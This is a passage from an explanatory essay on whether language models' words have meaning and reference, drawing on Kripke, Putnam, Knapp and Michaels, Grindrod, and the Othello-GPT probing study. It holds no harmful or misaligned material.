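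*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to real models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. The test detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the wrong direction, since the models usually gave entailed sentences a higher probability when the theory predicted a lower one. This is probably because people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain or sum up. Sentences that followed from the five before them made up 0.24 percent of Wikipedia and 1.88 percent of a collection of news articles. If writers always avoided redundancy, the figure should have been below 0.01 percent.

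The assumption about writers was therefore wrong, but the probabilities still carried information about entailment, and on the general datasets, models that predicted text better tended to do better on the reversed test. This is good evidence against the view that form contains no trace of meaning. It doesn't show that the models use this information when they answer questions. And entailment is a relation between sentences, so, like conceptual role, it doesn't settle what the words refer to. Every entailment between sentences about horses would still hold if the sentences were about schmorses.

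### From text to images and tools

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were divided in 2022 over whether a model could learn to understand language from text alone. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports survey answers, collected that May and June, from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. This rose to 67 percent for a model that also had access to something like images or sensor data. Only 36 percent thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

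The survey's respondents decided for themselves what "understand" meant, so two people who disagreed may just have been using the word differently. Only about 5 percent of those eligible responded. Americans were over-represented and were almost twice as likely as Europeans to agree about text-only models (61 percent against 31). Van Duijn and colleagues still cited the survey in 2026 to show that the field was split, but it predates ChatGPT's release, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

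The difference between 51 and 67 percent matters more now, because many leading systems are no longer text-only. When a model receives a photograph of a coconut, its internal vectors depend partly on light the coconut reflected. A model that can pick out the coconut in a picture of several fruits can do something the octopus could not. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* summarizes Searle's answer to the robot reply as the claim that cameras supply "just more Chinese". That answer does not help Bender and Koller, because they complained that the octopus lacked information about the world, and a camera provides such information.

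Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models that process images struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and report that many of the known problems persisted in 2026. These are faults in how models connect words to images, and they could affect some words much more than others. For example, a model might identify coconuts reliably and still misjudge whether one is under the table.

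Tools connect at least some words to the world more directly. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it. Unlike the octopus, which never handled a coconut, the agent acts on the thing that "file" refers to and receives the result. They note that this result usually reaches the model as more text and changes its parameters only if developers later use the record for training, and that the agent has no physical stake in what happens. But a person who reads an error message on a screen also learns about the file through text, and the message still depends on what happened to the file. The lack of lasting change matters more, because an agent that keeps no record has to learn the same lesson again next time.

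If Harnad is right that words with a direct connection to the world can give meaning to other words through definitions, a system might not need to perceive or handle everything it can meaningfully talk about. In current systems, words for files, programs and visible objects are the best candidates for a direct connection, while words for tastes and pains are much weaker candidates. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting through tools changes how a model represents words internally, so it is unclear how far any benefit extends to other words.

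Bender and Koller's criterion depends on what a system has learned from, not on how well it performs. A dog that knows the word "ball" meets it, and a model trained on pictures of balls might too, so the criterion doesn't reserve meaning for humans. But critics who relied on it when models learned only from text need a new argument if they want to dismiss images and the results of actions as more form.

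## The name "Peano" in a language model's output

Nobody alive has encountered Aristotle, but we can talk about him because we learned his name from other people. If a language model can borrow names in the same way, it may not matter that the model, like the octopus that never encountered a coconut, has had no contact with the things it "talks" about.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this idea with a pair of cases. At a picnic, you see that some ants have happened to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, then texts you the same sentence. He had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read a single line saying that Peano proved this in 1931. The line was wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, while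 the ants have said nothing about anyone.

Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because his only substantive belief about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel, and it would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen think that Luke refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants didn't get the name from anyone, but a model trained on the line that Luke read got it from people, as Luke did.

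### Kripke's chains and Putnam's trees

This explanation comes from the externalism that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. In Kripke's account, someone gives a thing a name, and other people learn the name and pass it on. When a later speaker uses the name, it refers to the thing originally given that name. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this is an idealisation, since many words have no single moment of origin.

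Luke might have no true beliefs about Peano. Even his belief that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano" could be false. Suppose everyone who knew Peano called him "Georg Kreisel", and historians renamed him later. Luke would still be referring to Peano.

In Putnam's best-known example, Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet our word referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ. When chemists later analysed the liquid on Earth, they discovered what water was without changing the word's meaning.

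Putnam also observed that many English speakers cannot tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that she defers to people who know about trees. A word's reference can therefore depend on present-day experts as well as on the word's past.

Externalism can explain a difference in reference that the conceptual-role view cannot. An externalist can accept that a model trained on text about horses and one trained on text about Dennett's schmorses would be identical, and still say that their words refer to different animals, just as "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's inputs are forms with a history of use, rather than bare forms, and that this history can determine reference even if the model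 has no access to it.

### Why externalists disagree about machines

Putnam did not think his own theory showed that machines could refer. Mandelkern and Linzen adapted their ants from his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), in which an ant happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. In the same book, he considered a machine that could converse as well as a person but had no sense organs and could do nothing except produce sentences. He argued that its talk of apples would no more refer to apples than the ant's line referred to Churchill. The machine did have a causal connection to apples through its programmers, who had seen some. Putnam thought this connection was too weak, partly because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if all apples ceased to exist.

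If that last reason applied to each word separately, it would imply that Luke can't refer to Peano either, since Peano died in 1932 and nothing that has happened to him since affects Luke's messages. Putnam's point is more plausible as a claim about a speaker's language as a whole. Luke can borrow "Peano" because he already has words for things he sees and handles, while a machine that only converses has no such words. Externalists can therefore agree that history determines what a borrowed name refers to and still disagree about who can borrow one.

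Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that counts against Putnam's restriction. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and is referring to Peano. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so we readily assume that he means to use words as his correspondents do. His case suggests that a speaker can borrow names without perceiving anything but text, but it doesn't show that a system without desires or intentions could do so.

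Putnam's objection also has less force against systems that receive images or operate other software. For text-only models, the most direct application of Kripke's theory is Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). Koch argues that when a model uses a name, the name keeps the reference it had in the training text, and he extends the argument to words for natural and social kinds. Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), called this strategy needlessly controversial and proposed an alternative based on J. L. Austin's theory of what people do with words. Koch defended the Kripkean version in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025). *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a third view, that a model's names do not belong to human chains of communication at all, but that its outputs can still be true or false. These writers mostly disagree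 about *how* a model's sentences come to be about things.

### The aardvark called Napoleon

The main objection to applying Kripke's theory to models comes from Kripke. He pointed out that someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to his pet aardvark. His use of the name traces back causally to the emperor, but he is talking about an aardvark. Kripke therefore required that people who learn a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. If a model cannot intend to keep a name's reference, the history of the name in its training text is irrelevant.

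Mandelkern and Linzen foresaw the objection and replied that a speaker needs, at most, an implicit intention to use the word in line with its history in her community. The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. Nor can it require explicit thoughts about reference or linguistic communities, since small children don't have them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this implicit intention, but they warn against expecting more of models than we expect of children.

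Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but think it must be specific. When someone learns the name "Peano" from a web page, she acquires a concept of Peano. She can combine this concept with others, and it explains when she uses the name. If she later calls her aardvark "Peano", she acquires a second concept, which explains what she says about the aardvark. A general intention to speak as others do would not determine which of the two she was talking about on a given occasion.

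This is a real improvement on Mandelkern and Linzen's account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that the design of language models rules out even implicit intentions of this kind, and here they are less convincing:

- Tokenizers divide text in whatever way is efficient to process, so the pieces often have no meaning of their own. That is true, but single letters have no meaning either, and people learn to read.
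- A model gives a string of characters the same vector whatever it means. Millions of people share the name "Muhammad", for instance. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system's name can denote the main causal source of the information it received in training. If that source is the boxer Muhammad Ali, Hattiangadi and Schoubye object, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. But only the initial vector is the same. Later layers adjust it to the context, as they do for "bat", so the boxer and the bank customer can end up with different vectors.
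- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its numbers stand for words. But nothing tells a neuron whether the signals it receives began in the eye or the ear.
- Developers train models to predict tokens, so any intentions a model had would be intentions to predict tokens. This is another version of the "just an X" fallacy.

A model might even satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of deference. They require the speaker to have an internal state that she acquired from other people's use of a name and that explains her own use of it. The "Texas" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from training on what people wrote, and it helps explain why the model output "Austin". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the feature is a concept, on the grounds that one could interpret a network's vectors in countless ways. But the same is true of patterns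 of firing neurons, and we don't conclude that people have no concepts.

The aardvark case therefore shows that, besides the name's history, something in whoever uses a name must link each use to one bearer, but it does not show that this must be a conscious decision. If someone tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot can then use the name for the aardvark when she asks about the animal's diet and for the emperor when she asks about Waterloo. This falls short of deciding what a name will mean, but keeping the two uses apart is much of what the two concepts were supposed to do.

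### A name that a model makes up

Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models have no beliefs or intentions and pass on existing meanings as libraries do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik inspired this view by describing language models as a cultural technology like the printing press.

The view needs an account of how a new sentence can inherit meaning. If a program copied words at random from a library, each copy of "Shakespeare" would still refer to the poet, as it would on a photocopy. But Lederman and Mahowald think that if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sequence as a whole would mean no more than marks blown into the sand by the wind. A different program might take this sentence from a book and change only the name, to produce "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has written that sentence before, but it is false,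 so it must mean something. It inherits the reference of "Plato" from one text and its structure from another.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale, because they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, whereas models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns. If people had written the same texts in a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, training would have produced the same model. That is true, but Luke would also have sent the same message if "Peano" had always been Gödel's name. For an externalist, this shows only that reference depends on more than what goes on inside the person or model using a name.

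A name the model invents is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald gave GPT-4 a guessing game in which it had to pick a historical person, refer to that person by an unrelated made-up name, state only facts and never reveal the answer. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century figure who wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and defending the third estate, the commoners. It said that Starlight played a critical part in the Revolution, grew increasingly suspicious of others, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety, the body that directed the Terror, and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

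Lederman and Mahowald take "Marion Starlight" to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. If it does, the reference cannot come from a chain of earlier uses, because they assume that nobody had called him that before. They consider whether it could come from people's intentions instead:

- **The user.** The person playing the game might intend the name to refer to whoever the clues describe. But suppose a random text generator had produced the prompt by chance. Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
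- **The developers.** A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model only to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names.
- **The reader.** Cappelen and Dever suggested that meaning can depend on what an interpreter could come to know. But if a frog had evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, and the frog would still not be using the English word.

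The case of the random prompt does not settle the question, because someone who thinks the user's intention supplies the reference can say that without a user the name refers to nobody. The reference could also be explained without any new intentions. People sometimes introduce a name by description, as when "Jack the Ripper" became the name of whoever had committed certain murders. "Marion Starlight" might likewise refer to whoever fits the clues, which are made up of old words with their own histories.

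Some of the clues may be wrong, which is a problem for this explanation. The most famous pamphlet in defence of the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. If GPT-4's clue was about that pamphlet, nobody fits the whole description. It is at least as natural to say that GPT-4 was describing Robespierre and made a mistake as to say that the name refers to whoever fits most of the description. If GPT-4 was describing Robespierre, something besides the clues connected the name to him.

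Someone could test this by stopping the game after the first clue, which fits millions of people, and asking many times from that same point where Starlight was born. If the model nearly always answered "Arras", Robespierre's birthplace, the network would seem to have already selected him. If it gave the birthplaces of several people, it would seem that the clues came first and Robespierre followed from them.

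Lederman and Mahowald prefer the solution that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. They base this on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts behaviour accurately, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. Attributing a desire to fall to an apple is a poor explanation because we can't say independently when the apple has that desire. Attributing beliefs to ELIZA is also a poor explanation, because its simple rules predict its mistakes better. But if you tell a modern chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history, you can predict much of what it will say about her by assuming that it believes you.

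On this view, the result of the birthplace test would be evidence about whether GPT-4 had the intention. But interpretationism is controversial, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names provide some evidence of intentions. They also have some sympathy for the opposite conclusion, that most of a model's words have borrowed meanings and the names it invents mean nothing.

### Do words refer at all?

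Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist account of human language as well. As internalists, they think that words are instructions to a mind's own conceptual system, and that people understand one another because their conceptual systems overlap. In their view people, not words, refer to things, so neither a model nor its words can refer to Peano.

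Baggio and Murphy's most useful objection is that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". The word "democracy" also has a history, but that history does not lead back to an object that someone once named. "Here" normally refers to where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. Baggio and Murphy are right that an argument about "Peano" does not automatically apply to such words. Their objection limits the externalist's conclusion but does not refute it for names.

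They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and suppose that it becomes as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that this would have no philosophical significance. This is not an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which gives no reason to think that the model's words refer, because nobody used the patterns it learned from to refer to anything. The example is a problem for those who think that fluency is enough for reference.

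Baggio and Murphy also want to say that a chatbot's claims can be false. "Peano taught in Bologna" could not be false if it were about nobody. They therefore suggest that such a sentence is *about* Peano in the sense that it concerns whatever it would concern if a person had produced it, although neither the words nor the model refers to him. For names, this gives the externalist most of what she wanted. The sentence is false because Peano taught in Turin, and that fact can make it false only if something connects the sentence to Peano rather than to Gödel. The reader's own concepts will not always provide that connection, because the reader may know as little about Peano as Luke does.

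### Reference in profiles

Many names belong to more than one person or place. The name "Paris" in a chatbot's answer has one chain of earlier uses that leads back to the capital of France and another that leads back to a town in Texas. Kripke's theory identifies what each chain leads to, but something about the particular use must determine which chain it continues.

Rhee's proposal in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) could help with this. He accepts that models can inherit reference from human use but criticises "referential atomism", the tendency to picture reference as a single link between one word and one thing. He thinks we refer through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections that lets us keep track of something. The profile for Paris includes that it is the capital of France, contains the Louvre and is different from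 Paris, Texas. Nobody uses the whole profile at once, and two people can talk about Paris while one pictures the Eiffel Tower and the other remembers a childhood trip.

Human profiles draw on perception and memory. According to Rhee, a model can have at most a derivative profile, which it gets from the traces that people's dealings with Paris have left in text. Training spreads these traces across the model's parameters, and the context determines which of them affect the output. For example, a model needs one part of the profile to continue "The Louvre is located in" and another to continue "Paris is the capital of". A question about Paris, Texas, requires a different profile.

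Profiles cannot replace chains of use. Before chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth had the same profile for "water" but referred to different liquids. Luke has hardly any profile of Peano but still refers to him. Rhee presents the proposal as an extension of externalism, and it works best as an account of how a speaker or a model selects one chain from several. The demand behind the aardvark case is that something in the user must tie each use of a name to one bearer. A model meets this demand if it reliably distinguishes the two Parises in its internal states as well as its answers. "Peano" is an easy case for externalists partly because the name has only one famous bearer, so a model has much less selecting to do.

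## Whether a sentence has meaning without a speaker's intention

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in *Against Theory* (1982) that a text means what its author intends it to mean. If they are right, the author decides which Paris a sentence is about, and a sentence that nobody intended has no meaning.

### The poem on the beach

Knapp and Michaels imagined someone walking along a beach who sees a receding wave leave a stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. She might conclude that a sea spirit wrote it. Otherwise she must put the marks down to an astonishing coincidence, and then, they thought, the marks "will merely seem to resemble words". According to *What if?*, Michaels has returned to this case in many later writings. Requiring an author's intention does not favour humans, since a sea spirit with intentions would count as an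 author.

In 2023 the journal *Critical Inquiry* ran a forum on language models, *Again Theory*, which used the essay as its framework. The forum's subtitle includes "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and others had coined for systems that imitate language without meaning anything by it. Knapp and Michaels's view implies that if language models have no intentions, the text they produce is like the poem left by the waves.

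*The Empirical Triumph of Theory* argues, by contrast, that the success of language models supports theories on which meaning is a collective phenomenon, such as Michel Foucault's. It calls it ironic that scholars trained on Foucault now appeal to the speaker's intention against machines. This complaint is fair against anyone who changed sides when chatbots appeared, but Knapp and Michaels had held their view for forty years. The models' success also shows only that patterns of collective use are enough to *produce* good sentences, and those sentences might still need an intention behind them to mean anything.

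The beach case cannot settle this, because the waves, unlike ordinary writers, have neither intentions nor a connection with English. They would have left the same marks if nobody had ever spoken English. Either lack could explain why the poem seems meaningless. A language model has a connection with English, so a better test would be a text that has this connection but that nobody intended.

Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, describes a newspaper article that should have said the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a plaque, but was printed with "plague" instead. Nobody intended this, yet readers have to understand what the printed sentence means to enjoy the mistake. Knapp and Michaels could insist that the newspaper had printed only marks that resemble the word "plague", but this is much harder to believe than the same claim about the waves.

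Hobbs's other main example is a pocket calculator that displays "169.88" when he subtracts 959.47 from 1129.35. Its designers never considered that calculation, but he can enter the result on his tax return and be legally responsible for it. This example is weaker, because the designers intended any number displayed to give the answer to the user's calculation. People can have a general intention like this without thinking of every case it covers.

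Hobbs contrasts the calculator with a program that prints English words at random. If it printed "Ronald Reagan is a communist", nobody would believe it, and he thinks that reading it as a text would be like seeing a dog in a cloud. This fits badly with his intuition that the poem on the beach does mean something, since the waves are at least as random. The contrast is still useful, because the calculator's display depends on the question and the rules of arithmetic, whereas nothing about Reagan affects what the random program prints. A chatbot's answer about Reagan depends on the question and on what people have written about him, so it is more like the calculator's display.

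### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more carefully for Knapp and Michaels's conclusion about language models. They claim that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions. They conclude that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, however useful.

Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying animal and says this. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners think she is talking about that. Most people would still say that her statement was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention made "bat" mean the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

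Interpreting many other expressions requires a similar choice. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" is probably Maya, but it may be Sita if Sita needs glasses to see that far. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

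Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all expressions by pointing out that sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves. The same string could mean different things in countless possible languages, and only convention gives it the meaning it has in English. English speakers also follow different conventions. In Canada "boot" means footwear, but in Britain it can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. A speaker must therefore intend, at least implicitly, to follow one set of conventions. She can't mean whatever she likes, because she needs some reason to think her audience will understand.

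They apply this even to the logical word "and". "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and an electronic AND gate similarly outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. But an engineer can use 1 to stand for a high voltage, a bright light or one state of anything else that has two. Following the pattern is therefore not enough to mean *and* unless the things being joined already have meanings.

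The bat example shows that a speaker's intention can determine which of its English meanings a sentence has, but not that the sentence is meaningless without that intention. If someone found the sentence on an anonymous scrap of paper, it would be ambiguous between two meanings, and it would be false on either of them if the window were empty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that without an intention there is no fact about what a sentence literally says, and they equate this with being meaningless. Even if they are right that selecting one meaning requires an intention, a chatbot's sentence could still have several possible meanings.

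### Whether a model separates the two bats

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the same implicit intention here as they do for names. Sita has separate concepts of the two kinds of bat, much as someone with an aardvark called Peano has separate concepts of the aardvark and the mathematician. She means the animal if her concept of the animal explains what she says. A machine might be able to meet this modest requirement.

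Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model gives "bat", like "Muhammad", one vector whatever the word means. Older systems did have this limitation. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that Word2vec, a method from 2013, gave each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether the text was about rivers or money.

In a transformer, only the initial vector for "bat" is the same in every context. The attention mechanism then compares it with the vectors of the words around it and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. In simplified form, the new vector is

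*v*′ = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where each *v* on the right comes from one word in the context and each *w* is that word's weight. Training adjusts how the model makes the comparison and what each word contributes, so "umpire" and "cave" can change the vector for "bat" in different ways.

Different vectors help only if the differences have something to do with meaning. Grindrod reports that the best systems for deciding which sense a word has in context use vectors of this general kind. He also describes how Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained classifiers on the internal vectors of the model BERT and found information about grammatical structure, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. One needs this last kind of information to work out who was wearing the red glasses. The classifiers' success is evidence against the claim that a model's vectors cannot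 contain such information, though it does not prove that BERT used it.

Part of the argument survives. A text-only model's vectors depend entirely on the text, so two uses of "bat" that follow identical text have identical vectors. Two people who have had the same conversation can still mean different things by "bat", because one may have looked at the window. Suppose a chatbot outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" without any context. As in the "Marion Starlight" test, one could ask it repeatedly whether the bat was alive. If the answers varied, nothing in the model would seem to have determined which kind of bat the sentence was about. But chatbots mostly produce sentences in reply to questions, which usually make clear what the sentence is about, and a model that receives images could be given a picture of the window.

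Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and these beliefs lead her to her answer. They say the model has stored only which tokens are likely to occur together and has no memories about Jackson Heights. But the network that went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin seems to have combined two pieces of information much as Sita does. Their description may be accurate for some answers, but it does not follow from the fact that a model calculates with tokens.

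Their other contrast concerns randomness. A setting called the temperature controls how often a model outputs something other than the most probable token. Sita may choose between several ways of giving directions, but all of them express the same belief, whereas a model's random choices can lead to contradictory answers. Engineers can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and it would be odd if this made the outputs meaningful. The contradictions are a better objection, because no single belief can explain incompatible answers to the same question. They are a good reason to doubt that a belief lies behind the model's answers on that topic, though not on topics where its answers are stable.

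To defend their general conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to show that a model's internal states cannot represent bats even when those states reliably separate the two senses of "bat". Showing that the model starts with one vector for both senses is not enough.

### Meaning from an existing language

Grindrod agrees with sceptics that training a model to predict text does not give it mental states about the world, since a model could learn to continue an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But he thinks it does not follow that the model's outputs are meaningless. A theory of how thoughts come to be about things need not apply to words, because anyone who uses a word relies on a language that already exists.

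He draws on Emma Borg's point about the view that linguistic meaning comes from speakers' intentions. Even if people needed intentions to establish the conventions of English, it doesn't follow that every later use of those conventions requires an intention. A traffic light, for example, has no intentions when it turns red, but red still means stop. Engineers did install the light for this purpose, so the example shows only that whatever produces a signal need not have intentions, not that meaning could exist without any.

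Grindrod then applies two theories of language to the models. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that names depend on "naming practices". A naming practice includes the information, some of it possibly false, that a community associates with a thing. "Producers" can recognise the thing and add information from their own dealings with it. "Consumers" use the name by drawing on information that others have supplied, as everyone alive today must with the name "Aristotle".

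Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They can answer questions about the bearer of a name, rephrase their answers and add detail, which suggests they have stored the relevant information. He also cites tests of whether a model can work out what kind of thing a name stands for, such as identifying the person, place and organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". Early models showed some ability to do this, but it is weaker evidence because the grammar reveals much of the answer. Grindrod thinks models can never be producers, since they do not interact with things directly. This is less clear for newer systems, because a model that recognises the Eiffel Tower in a new photograph has at least one of the abilities Evans expected of producers.

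Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several people or things can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to choose between meanings. He suggests Eliot Michaelson's "futurism", according to which later events can help determine what a word referred to. On this view, if a chatbot outputs the sentence about the bat and then recommends opening the window so that it can fly away, "bat" referred to the animal all along.

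This is plausible for a chatbot, but it would give the wrong result for Sita if her listeners went on talking about the sports equipment. Grindrod's more promising suggestion is that a word may have more than one kind of meaning on the same occasion. One kind depends on what the speaker has in mind, and another is the words' public meaning. A text without a speaker's intention could then have only the public kind, as the misprint about Pioneer 10 does.

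Ruth Millikan, whose theory is the other one, holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. People keep using statements, for instance, because statements often give hearers true beliefs. Statements do this by corresponding to how things are, much as the features of a honeybee's dance correspond to where nectar is. A particular statement has this function because of the history of such uses, and keeps it even if nobody believes the statement. Its meaning therefore doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind.

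On Millikan's account, the poem on the beach is meaningless because the history of English played no part in producing it. She can therefore agree with Knapp and Michaels about the poem without accepting that meaning requires an intention. The history of English does help explain a language model's output, however, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use each word.

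Grindrod does not extend this to a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, because he thinks its analysis of language is too shallow to capture why people use the words they do. But such a program outputs "States" after "United" because people have so often used that phrase to name the country, which seems to be the right sort of history for the phrase to inherit its meaning. It would be better to distinguish words from sentences. The program's words and stock phrases can inherit meanings from earlier uses, but it has no way of fitting a whole sentence to a subject. A large model has a way of doing this, even though it often gets the subject wrong.

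### Why meaningless text would still be useful

If chatbots' sentences are meaningless, it is surprising that millions of people learn from reading them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply a substitute, "ersatz" meaning. If an ant left a trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader might automatically take it to be about an animal. She would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it, and if pressed, she would agree that the trail itself meant nothing.

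Freire and colleagues call a related tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People perceive a mind behind text that resembles what minds produce, even when they know it came from a computer. Freire and colleagues add that such impressions are not always mistaken. The tendency would make a chatbot's sentences seem meant whether or not anyone meant them, so the impression is poor evidence either way.

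Pretending can also be a good way to learn. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. You assume that the answer is relevant, as you would with a helpful person, so you take "bats" to mean the animals. This interpretation is more likely to teach you something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the strange consequence that someone who took the answer to be about sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, because there was nothing to understand. She would only have chosen a less useful interpretation.

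The pretence explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the result is so often true. If readers applied the same pretence to ant trails, they would learn nothing about mammals. The chatbot's answers are often true partly because developers trained it on text in which people used "bat" for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and say that a reliable sign need not be language. Tree rings show a tree's age, although they have no literal meaning. But the chatbot's answer, unlike tree rings, is informative only to people who read it by the conventions of its language, which makes it much more like a sentence.

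*Asymmetric Communication* also gives readers a central role, but does not treat what they do as pretence. It holds that a model's outputs acquire meaning when people take them up and judge them by shared standards, while the model itself is committed to nothing. By those standards, a reader who takes the answer about flying mammals to be about sports equipment is mistaken. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, similarly holds that models calculate meaning, but that this calculation has a fundamentally different place in our world even where the results look like ours.

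On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a chatbot's outputs are not testimony, because nobody is asserting anything. They leave open how people can gain knowledge from these outputs. One answer is that people can rely on a chatbot as they rely on an instrument, to the extent that it has proved accurate on the kind of question they are asking. Anyone who accepts Grindrod's view may need the same answer, since a sentence can have a meaning in English without anyone vouching for its truth.

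## A network trained on Othello moves and what its internal states represent

Whether a chatbot refers to the animal when it writes "bat" may depend on what the model's internal states represent. This is hard to check in a language model, whose training text is about almost everything, and much easier in a network trained only on records of a board game, because researchers know exactly what those records describe. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether such a network merely learns which moves tend to follow which or forms an internal record of the board.

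In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

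### Learning from lists of moves

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. Each game was a sequence of tokens, one for each square played. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares were next to each other. Like a language model, it was trained only to predict the next token.

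On new games, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Another version, trained on a much smaller set of human championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time.

The network could not have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues repeated the training without games that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on sequences the network had never encountered was still only 0.02 percent. But it might have learned many rules of thumb about moves without keeping track of the board, so the researchers examined its internal states.

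### Reading the board and then editing it

A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output. The Othello probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which do little more than compute weighted sums of the activations. These were wrong at least 20 percent of the time with the trained network, not much better than the 27 percent error rate with an untrained one. More complex, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time with the trained network, but at least 25 percent with the untrained one.

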